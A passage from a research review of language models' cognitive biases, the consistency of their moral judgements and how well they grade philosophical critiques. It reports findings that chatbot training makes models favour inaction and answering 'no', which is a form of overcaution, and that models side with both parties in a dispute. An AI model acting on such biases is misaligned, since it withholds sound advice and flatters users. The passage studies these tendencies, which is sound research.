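Only anchoring went in the human direction, and it did so in all seven models. Framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion went in the opposite direction in all seven. With five scenarios per bias, however, only anchoring and framing were statistically significant after correcting for the number of biases. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have made them overcorrect, but the experiment did not test this.

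The loss aversion results make the conclusion about reasoning harder to interpret. Kraishan notes that someone who simply maximised expected value would also get a negative score on these scenarios. Yet the two versions of a scenario are supposed to differ only in something irrelevant, so that person should answer both the same way and score 0. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a sensible response to a real difference between the versions. Loss aversion makes up about 44% of the combined size of the six averages. If longer reasoning made a model better at calculating expected value, its apparent bias could increase while its decisions improved.

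The finding on anchoring doesn't have this problem, and no amount of reasoning in the study weakened the bias. A single instruction to repeat every number in the question before answering reduced the score on all five anchoring scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

### Medical advice

Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (*NEJM AI*), found much stronger human-like biases. They used clinical cases to test GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro for ten biases. According to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, they told the models to answer as 500 doctors with various specialties and years of experience.

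GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates, but in only 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among doctors in earlier research. GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible cause when the description of a patient began with coughing up blood, but did so only 26% of the time when it began with the patient's chronic lung disease. GPT-4 rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of answers if the patient later died, and in none if the patient recovered.

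GPT-4 could have shown larger gaps even if it was no more easily swayed than a typical doctor. Doctors differ from each other, whereas 500 answers from one model mostly reflect the same tendencies, whatever role the prompt assigns. Suppose 60% of doctors recommend an operation when they read survival rates and 40% when they read death rates, a gap of 20 points. A model that always gave the doctors' most common answer would recommend it 100% of the time in the first case and never in the second, a gap of 100 points. Wang and Redelmeier found that the simulated doctor's characteristics made little difference to the biases, as we would expect if the roles hardly changed the model's answers.

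Gemini's biases differed from GPT-4's. Petrova reports that Gemini showed no framing effect in the lung cancer case and that some of its other biases ran in the opposite direction from people's. So even in 2024, a strong human-like bias in one model was weak evidence that another model would share it.

GPT-4 was also much less biased than GPT-3.5 on medical questions with an answer key. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* added misleading statements of the kind that trigger biases to exam questions. GPT-4's accuracy, which was 72.7% without them, fell by an average of 5.1%, compared with 17.8% for GPT-3.5. Statements that many other people favoured a wrong answer reduced GPT-4's accuracy the most, by 14%.

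### Why the results differ

These studies measure different things, and their findings can all be true. The most important difference is whether a model could discover its error from the question alone. Someone who answers that the ball costs 10 cents can work out that the bat must then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the question. But if a manager allocates 60% of a budget after hearing the number 74, nothing in the working shows that the answer would otherwise have been 50%, and either figure is reasonable. The bias appears only when a researcher compares answers to the two versions of the question, and the model is never given both.

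This would explain why reasoning greatly reduced content effects in the syllogisms of Bertolazzi and colleagues, and helped with counterintuitive probability problems, but had no reliable effect in Kraishan's study. It also fits an exception found by Wang and Redelmeier, in which GPT-4 showed no bias when it had to interpret a positive virus test. People often neglect how rare a disease is in such cases, but the right answer can be calculated.

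Explicit rules should protect a model in the same way. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on decisions that had to follow fixed rules, with and without an emotional story. Among the usable answers, the story made no difference in any of the nine scenarios.

Reasoning could reduce framing effects, but only if the model restates the figures, for example by converting a 90% survival rate into a 10% death rate. Kraishan cites a study by Knipper and colleagues in which two reasoning models were less affected by framing than other models but had no similar advantage on other biases.

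Anchoring is harder to judge because moving towards a number is sometimes sensible. Somebody who asks whether you will spend more than 74% may be hinting at what is normal. Findings on anchoring in reasoning models are also mixed, according to the review in Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Two studies found less anchoring in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations, while another found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were prompted to ignore the anchor.

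In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, a position paper from July 2026, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji claim that models exaggerate human biases, and do so more with each generation. This clearly does not hold for the classic puzzles, but their claim is about social judgement, where developers have few checkable answers they can use to train biases out of models.

### Models released since mid-2026

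GPT-4 and most of the models in Kraishan's study are well behind the best models of late 2026. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models in November, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They also used a task more like a real job, in which a model had to answer a question about a fictional world by searching 19 to 29 short documents and choosing which to open. Because the facts were invented, the model could not have memorised the answer.

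In the anchoring test, the first page of results contained one document that supported the right answer, one that supported a wrong answer, and one neutral document. The researchers swapped the order of the first two. For comparison, they gave the models the full text of all the relevant evidence at once, with the document supporting either the right or the wrong answer at the top.

Another test began with a record of ten unsuccessful steps, to see whether models would persist with a failing approach, as people do when they have already invested effort in it. The researchers compared this with an equally long record of neutral work. In a test of confirmation bias, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The effects, in percentage points, were:

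| | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More wrong answers when the wrong document came first in a search | 15.0 | 26.0 | 33.0 | 45.5 |
| The same with all the evidence supplied | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Less switching to a new approach after failed work | 8.0 | 15.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Lower accuracy after a wrong suggestion | −2.0 | −2.0 | 43.5 | 42.0 |

The order of the results mattered a great deal when the models had to search, but hardly at all when they could see all the documents at once. One reason is that a searching model could stop before it opened the better document. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in the 58 cases where it opened the right document, but it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the cases where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, adopted the wrong answer in 69% of cases even after opening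 the right document. Some trust in the top result is reasonable, because ordinary search engines try to put the best results first, but that doesn't justify ignoring better evidence the model has already opened.

The results on failed work also suggest that a model can behave like people without the same causes. Psychologists have linked people's tendency to persist partly to a sense of personal responsibility for the earlier decision. But the models' behavior did not detectably change with whether the record described the work as their own or somebody else's.

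The wrong suggestion had no harmful effect on Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, but it greatly reduced the accuracy of both GPT-5.6 models, whose searches found evidence against the suggestion much less often. Two companies' models from the same period can therefore differ widely on one of the best-known human biases. Prompts that told models to look at opposing evidence did not reliably help, and sometimes a model opened more of that evidence and still became less accurate.

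Jhang tested another remedy in October and November 2026, on models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When people make several estimates of the same quantity, the average is often more accurate than a single estimate. Jhang therefore asked models for either one answer or five weighted estimates, on tests of anchoring, hindsight, base rates, preference for the status quo, and combined events like those in the Linda problem. Of 45 comparisons planned in advance, 11 showed a difference in the expected direction. Only one comparison showed a difference as large as the minimum Jhang had set for a meaningful effect, and in that comparison asking for five estimates increased the error.

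This may be partly because the five estimates are not independent, since they come from a single response. In one printed example, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, is both a long-haul truck driver and a member of a birdwatching club. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5%, and their weighted average was 1.925%.

Newer models still do better than people on some of these tests. A model can, for example, catch the error from the Linda problem on its own. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people.

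## How reliable models are on moral questions

Grading a model's moral verdicts as right or wrong requires taking a side in ethics, so researchers test whether the verdicts are consistent. They can ask a model the same question twice, reword the question without changing its substance, or reverse it so that the same opinion requires the opposite answer.

### Contradictions without an answer key

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a case about a doctor whose colleague illegally gives vital medicine to poor people for free. Suppose the doctor asks a model whether she should report it, and the model says no. In a new conversation, she asks whether she should keep silent, and it says no again. Keeping silent means not reporting, so she can't follow both answers, and at least one is bad advice whether or not reporting is right.

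Two noes can be consistent if "Should I?" means "Am I obliged to?", because she may then do either. But models hardly ever defend two noes this way. Elkins and Chun (2026) consider this reading of their results in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, but only 1 of the 198 labels in their hand-coded sample recorded a judgment that an act was merely permissible.

A model's contradictions also give a minimum error rate. Suppose a model answers two versions of each question, both versions have the same right answer, and its verdicts differ on 20% of the questions. At least one verdict in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 10% of all its verdicts are wrong.

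The test gives a minimum number of errors but no maximum. A model that told everybody to keep silent, about murder as well as free medicine, would never contradict itself on these questions, so passing the test doesn't show that a verdict is right. The minimum holds only if the two versions of a question have the same right answer, which is harder to guarantee in ethics than in arithmetic because people disagree about which details matter.

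### Preferring inaction and preferring "no"

A model might tell the doctor not to report her colleague because it thinks reporting is wrong, because it favours doing nothing, or because it favours the word "no". One question cannot separate these explanations, but four can:

| Question | Favours reporting | Favours inaction | Favours "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has been sent. Should she report him? | yes | no | no |
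| Nothing has been sent. Should she keep silent? | no | yes | no |
| A report goes out tomorrow. Should she cancel it? | no | no | no |
| A report goes out tomorrow. Should she let it go out? | yes | yes | no |

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports both of the last two tendencies. It compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with people in three studies. The first used 22 realistic dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285 people. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water in a drought (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

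In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and their omission bias was stronger than people's. Dolan reports that this happened whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so strict rule-following alone does not explain the bias.

In the other dilemmas, the models were more altruistic than people, but this too depended on whether the altruistic option required action. People chose that option about half the time whether or not it required action, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action. When it required none, such as staying in a job that you hate but that helps many people, they chose it 99.25% of the time on average.

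The second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias and also found the preference for "no". Most of the models gave opposite advice depending on how the question was worded, but people did not. The third study repeated the test with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from the web forum Reddit. 404 Media reports that the wording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

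So people share one of the models' two tendencies, but not the preference for "no". The comparison may exaggerate the shared tendency, because a model that always gives the most common human answer will look more biased than people do. This may have happened with GPT-4's medical advice. Always giving the most common human answer can't explain the preference for "no", because that answer changes when the question is reversed.

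### Where the two biases come from

In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the version Meta trained as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

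The base model alone would be weak evidence for this, since its answers may barely depend on the question. Centaur is a better comparison because it was also trained further, on how people respond to questions like these, yet did not acquire the biases. However, all three versions come from one model family. Itzhak and colleagues traced most of the biases they measured to pretraining, so different biases may well have different origins.

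If Cheung and colleagues are right, the models' omission bias resembles a human bias but comes from what companies and raters consider good behaviour in a chatbot, not directly from human text. That behaviour may include caution about recommending drastic steps. Raters also have trouble noticing the preference for "no", because they normally judge answers to one question at a time, and each "no" can look sensible until somebody compares it with the answer to the reversed question. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that such ratings are not enough to detect these biases and that developers also need the methods of cognitive psychology.

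### Negated statements

In January 2026, Elkins and Chun found a similar tendency to reject everything, mainly in small models. They gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. The models had to agree or disagree with statements of the form "They should do this" or "They should not do this", and answered each statement 30 times.

The four smallest models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, rejected 76% of the positive statements and 77% of the negative ones. However we pair the answers, a model must have rejected both a statement and its opposite in at least 53% of the pairs (76 + 77 − 100).

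The commercial models, including three from the GPT-5 series and two from Claude 4.5, were mostly steadier, though several still shifted substantially. Negation also reduced agreement between models, from 73% on the positive statements to 59% on the negative ones. Removing the randomness from the models' answers did not make them less sensitive to wording, so the contradictions were not just noise.

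The size of these effects is less certain, because the models were forced to choose between "agree" and "disagree". People who read a sample of the full responses found that the forced choice overstated real endorsement by 38%, since some responses hedged or declined to take a position. In 13% of the coded responses, the reasoning contradicted the model's stated decision. Elkins and Chun also did not test the statements on human participants, who might be confused by some of the negations too.

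### Omission bias when moral theories disagree

Cheung and colleagues had only 13 moral dilemmas, most of them about whether to break a rule for the greater good. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues published a larger test that covers other moral conflicts. It was built in three steps:

1. They took 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios from an earlier test and had GPT-5 rewrite them in pairs. Both versions have the same two possible outcomes, but a different one happens if nobody acts. In the doctor's case, one version asks whether she will report her colleague, and the other asks whether she will withdraw a report that is about to go in.
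2. GPT-4.1-mini answered both versions in the role of five moral philosophers: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist, who gives priority to relationships and dependence, and a contractualist, who asks which act nobody could reasonably reject.
3. They kept the 218 scenarios in which at least one philosopher consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite outcome.

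The models being tested then answered both versions without playing a role. A model that said yes to one and no to the other counted as consistent, whichever outcome it favoured, so the test doesn't penalise a model for siding with Kant or with the utilitarians. Two noes counted as omission bias and two yeses as action bias. These are the results for 7 of the 13 models:

| | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
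|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4o said yes to both more often than no to both, so not all models have an excessive preference for inaction. Lee and colleagues tested two sizes of model in three families, and the larger model had less omission bias in each. The biggest difference was between two Llama 3.1 models, at 49.1% for the smaller and 11.0% for the larger.

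Selecting scenarios in step 3 raised these figures. For the eight models in the main test, omission bias averaged about 30% on the selected scenarios but about 17% on scenarios drawn at random from the whole pool. The models are therefore more consistent on typical dilemmas than the table suggests.

The test also can't distinguish a tendency to favor inaction from a tendency to answer "no", because both versions ask whether to do something, like the first and third questions about the doctor. Adding questions worded like the other two would separate these tendencies. Lee and colleagues also didn't test people, so we don't know how often a person would say "no" to both versions.

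They also tried four ways of prompting the eight main models. The average results were:

| | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, then argue the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer, then imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

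Step-by-step reasoning halved omission bias, but about half of that reduction reappeared as action bias. It helped in the doctor's case, where Llama 3.1 70B, when it had to answer at once, answered no both to reporting the colleague and to withdrawing the report. When it reasoned first, its reasoning gave the most weight to the patients' need for the medicine both times, so it answered no to reporting and yes to withdrawing.

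The last two prompts sound like good advice but made matters worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a tentative answer often starts with "no" and then uses its reasoning to justify it. This is consistent with the prompts' different effects, though the prompts also differ in other ways. Stating a principle first usually helped, but it raised omission bias in Llama 3.1 8B from 49.1% to 89.6%.

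### Retelling everyday disputes

Most people who ask a model for moral advice tell it a story about a flatmate or a relative, and they could tell the same story in many ways. In March 2026, van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how much the telling matters, in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then altered each post in 11 ways:

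- Three surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as the weather.
- Two changes of point of view retold the story without the forum's slang, either in the first person, ending with "Am I at fault?", or in the third person.
- Six persuasive additions put in a short remark, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

Four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. They had to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or say that they needed more information. The researchers compared each verdict with the one the same model most often gave in three readings of the original post. They also recorded how often those three readings disagreed:

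| | Disagreed in three readings of the same post | Changed by a surface edit | Changed by point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits changed verdicts little more than chance did. But the first column overstates the effect of chance, because it counts a disagreement if any of three verdicts differs. If a model departs from its usual verdict once in 20 tries, about 14% of sets of three verdicts will contain a disagreement, but a single new verdict will differ from the usual one only 5% of the time. Surface edits probably changed some verdicts, though not many.

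The effect of point of view is far too large to be due to chance. If changing the point of view doesn't change the right verdict, the models must have been wrong in at least 12% of cases, averaged over the two versions. Across all the alterations, 58% of the changed verdicts switched between blaming the narrator and clearing them.

Much of the effect may come from the forum's style rather than from who tells the story. Verdicts changed in 27.3% of cases when the story was moved to the third person, and in 21.3% when it stayed in the first person and lost only the forum's style. A model that recognises a forum post might partly predict what the forum would say, much as it continues an astronomy textbook differently from a flat-earth post. The researchers did not test this explanation, but they could by adding the forum's slang to stories from elsewhere.

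Verdicts were least stable where blame was shared. The alterations changed 54.0% of the models' original verdicts that nobody was at fault, compared with 8.9% of those that blamed the other party. Many of these cases are presumably close calls. A person who thinks two options are equally good may pick either without making a mistake, but a good adviser would say that the case is close.

The format of the question also mattered. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to a separate part of the prompt changed 22.5%. These figures come from 100 unaltered posts, chosen so that each of four verdicts was equally common. This overrepresented the unstable verdicts, so the format would probably matter less for an ordinary mix of posts. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that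 models' answers can change when the options are labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models the story without instructing them to judge it, the share of replies that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered support and practical advice. We may therefore learn little about what an ordinary user hears from a test that demands a verdict. The researchers also cite a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues in which models given opposing accounts of such conflicts sided with both parties in nearly half of the cases, so two people in a quarrel could each consult the same model and both come away believing they were right.

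### When a verdict ought to change

Some of these changes may be good moral judgment. People rightly judge a case differently when the circumstances differ, and rewording a story can suggest different circumstances. In one forum post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her very anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

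Flattery would have pushed the verdict the other way, so it doesn't explain this change. The change isn't obviously a mistake, because a man who shows no doubt after upsetting his girlfriend may well have been overbearing. But the sentence describes his opinion after the event, not what he did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that verdicts may reasonably respond to the persuasive additions, and that even a change of point of view can subtly alter morally relevant details, such as how intentional an act seems.

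*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) varied the context of dilemmas in which somebody can do good by breaking a moral rule, for example by killing a gang leader to save hostages. The changed versions spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into a relative or friend, so that the hostages became "your family". Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

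People changed their minds by similar amounts. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, the shifts were 12.2 points for a personal relationship, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits. Most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits, which moved people least. Models and people also tended to shift on different scenarios. The rank correlation between Claude Sonnet 4.5's shifts and people's was 0.40 for benefits, 0.20 for suffering and 0.09 for relationships, though 20 scenarios are too few to measure this precisely.

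Agreement with people would not show that a model's moral judgments are right. Many people believe that they owe more to their own family than to strangers, while a strict utilitarian thinks that family ties should make no difference to whether the gang leader dies. Whether a model that ignores the relationship is more consistent or is missing something that matters depends on which view is right. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that many biases serve people well in many circumstances, so anyone who removes biases from a model has to choose which ones to keep.

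Omission bias raises the same difficulty. In one of Lee and colleagues' scenarios, you have hit a deer with your car and badly injured it. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely either waits for your word or, in a second version, will do it unless you stop him. If you neither give the word in the first version nor stop him in the second, the deer is left suffering in one and killed in the other, so your choices count as omission bias. But someone who thinks that ordering a killing needs a stronger justification than failing to prevent one could make both choices without contradiction.

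So the test allows for disagreement about which outcome is better, but not about whether it matters who sets events in motion. Lee and colleagues say that their measure doesn't imply that action is morally better than inaction. But a high score is clear evidence of unreliability only if the distinction between acting and allowing is mistaken, or if the model's other answers contradict it.

Models' preference for answering "no" has no such defence, because no serious moral theory says that the doctor should neither report her colleague nor keep silent. Verdicts that change with the label on an option have no such defence either. These results are the best evidence that models are unreliable on moral questions, because people can accept them without settling a moral dispute.

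### Longer reasoning and newer models

In the previous section, reasoning helped most when a model could discover its mistake from the question alone, and the moral tests roughly fit that pattern. A model can avoid rejecting both a statement and its opposite just by working out what its answer implies. Elkins and Chun found that the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to framing than the ordinary version. But even the best reasoning models had trouble with more complicated negations.

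Reasoning helped less with moral difficulties than with logical ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and their verdicts still changed 19.4% of the time. The models often rechecked their conclusions, but mainly in hard cases. When they rechecked under all three formats of the question, the three verdicts matched only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. Sauter and Schirmer likewise found that switching on reasoning only marginally changed how much context influenced the models.

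The newest models in these studies include Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3 and members of the GPT-5 series. None of the studies covers the models that Xiao and Yu tested in November 2026, such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. There are some signs of improvement in the older results. Larger models had less omission bias than smaller ones in the same family, and the commercial models mostly handled negation better than the small ones. Sauter and Schirmer also found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to context than older ones and followed moral rules more strictly, which is an improvement only if the context should not have mattered.

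## How reliable models are in philosophical argument

Checking for contradictions is of limited use in philosophy, because one philosopher can defend free will and another can deny it without either contradicting themselves. To assess how well a model reasons about such questions, researchers need to grade something other than its conclusion.

### Grading critiques instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which includes the argument about Aunt Dahlia, contains critiques rated by experts. Each critique responds to a position, which can be anything from a single claim to a long essay. The idea is that people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about how much an objection damages a particular argument for it.

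Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, and Bob objects that it works poorly when total well-being is infinite. The objection is sensible if Alice said nothing about infinity, but nearly irrelevant if she limited her proposal to finite cases. A utilitarian and a Kantian can agree on both points, but only if they know what Alice claimed.

The version from September 2025 has 951 critiques of 442 positions, on subjects including ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory and AI safety. Models wrote 478 of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, and a single rating sometimes took more than half an hour, according to the release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*. The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

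| Dimension | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Centrality | The position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | The critique completely refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | Everything the critique says is true |
| Clarity | A reader can work out exactly what the critique is arguing |
| Dead weight | Nothing in the critique contributes to its argument |
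| Single issue | The critique sticks to one objection |
| Overall | The critique refutes the position and has no other serious faults |

A critique's centrality and strength are hard to separate. Showing that a voting system fails an unimportant test could count as a strong attack on a minor point or a weak attack on the whole system. Cooper and colleagues therefore multiply the two scores, since on either reading the product measures how far the critique refutes the position.

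### A critique that misled Claude Opus 4

One critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is that its first premise, that she believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, already contains an "ought". The raters scored this critique close to 0 because the premise only reports a belief. A newspaper can likewise report that the mayor thinks the town ought to ban cars without taking a position on the ban.

Claude Opus 4 gave the critique 0.9. It correctly noted that the premise describes a belief, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", and called this a well-known fallacy in attempts to get an "ought" from an "is". The premise doesn't commit that fallacy, because it could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations, though some such attempts do. Several models made a similar mistake on the altered Monty Hall problem, where they gave the famous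 answer without checking that it applied. A hurried philosophy student might also make this mistake, but Cooper and colleagues don't report how often people do.

They describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Worked examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some, but not all, of these failures.

### Two ways to score a model

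The first scoring function measures only how a model ranks different critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques, the penalty is zero if the model ranks them in the same order as the human rater, the difference between the human's two overall scores if it reverses the order, and half that difference if it rates them equally. If the human scores are 0.45 and 0.43, reversing the order adds a penalty of only 0.02, which makes sense because the human barely preferred one to the other. For two critiques that Emery Cooper, the main rater, scored at 0 and 1, the penalty is 1. The function averages these penalties over the pairs for each position and then over all the positions.

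The second function compares the ratings themselves. If the human gave the critique at least 0.5 for clarity, the loss is:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the model's rating and the human's. For less clear critiques, the loss averages only the differences in clarity and overall score, because people can't reliably rate the strength of a critique they don't understand.

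Cooper gave the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0 for strength, correctness and overall quality, and 1 for centrality. Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength, 1 for correctness and 0.9 for overall quality, and agreed with her on centrality and the other ratings. Its loss was therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, about three times its average of 0.242 on the whole dataset.

### How the models did

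These are some of the results on the first scoring function, where lower is better:

| | Ranking loss |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.016 to 0.024 either side of these figures, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. But newer and larger models clearly tended to judge critiques better, and the ranking resembled those from tests of general ability. Cooper and colleagues had thought this might not happen, because training a model to please users or to be safe could make it worse at questioning widely accepted ideas.

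Models did less well at giving the right absolute scores. Only a few of the best models had a lower squared error than a program that gives every critique the dataset's average score, a little over 0.3.

Extended thinking made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models in which only one model used extended thinking. With it, the ranking loss fell in six pairs, rose in three and stayed the same in one, never changing by more than 0.015. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophical argument.

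The prompt told both models in each pair to think step by step, so the comparison shows only that extended thinking added little to ordinary written working, not that reasoning is useless here. A small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) compared written working with none. With written working, the ranking loss of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 0.065 to 0.050, and that of Qwen 3.6-27B from 0.108 to 0.100.

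### How far the human raters agree

The scores would mean little if experts disagreed with each other as much as models disagree with them. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, measured with the second scoring function. GPT-5, the best model, had a loss of 0.208.

Six raters also checked 52 critiques more closely, although two of them rated only some. They first worked alone, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. Before the discussion, their ratings differed from the average of the final ratings by 0.081 to 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. Afterwards, they differed by 0.058 to 0.069. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, since each rater's final scores are part of the average.

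Raters could have come to agree during the discussion out of politeness or fatigue, although they were told to change a rating only in response to a specific consideration. In one case, raters who held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed about how strong the critique was. This fits the basic idea of the dataset, though it is only one case.

Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the view that poverty doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compares somebody born without legs to somebody whose government removed their legs just after birth. It would be odd, according to the critique, to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the example was, and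 they couldn't settle that using the rubric. When an argument rests on an intuition, grading the argument raises much the same problem as grading its conclusion.

Cooper and colleagues point out other limits. Critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, so a model could score quite well by recognising who wrote each critique. Many positions have only one critique, or only bad ones, which makes the rankings noisy. The raters found differences of interpretation a bigger problem than differences of intuition, but other raters might have produced different results. Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and Cooper alone rated 946 of the 951 critiques.

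### Scores in 2026

The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI says its main score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combined this score with two others. One comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, such as how to act when somebody can predict your choice. The other measures consistency on philosophical and similar subjects. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives "A and B" a higher probability than another copy of it gives "A" alone. People make the same kind of error when they think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

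The critiques count for 60% of the index and the other two tests for 20% each. The highest possible score is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, and scores have risen fairly steadily since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, so most of the remaining room for improvement is in judging critiques and in consistency.

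Models that scored 85 on the critiques would agree with these experts about as closely as noise in the ratings allows, but they could still share any mistakes the experts make.

### Counterexamples to definitions

Judging an argument is only part of philosophy. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, tested whether models can improve a definition by finding cases that it gets wrong, a method at least as old as Plato. They chose 20 concepts, including friend, game, weed, lying and forgiving, and wrote a simple definition of each. A friend, for example, was "a person you like who also likes you". They then repeated two steps:

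1. One copy of a model describes a case that the definition misclassifies.
2. Another copy revises the definition to deal with that case, without merely listing exceptions.

In one set of trials, Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs for 10 rounds. In another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random for 50 rounds. Opus 4.5 then judged the results of both sets.

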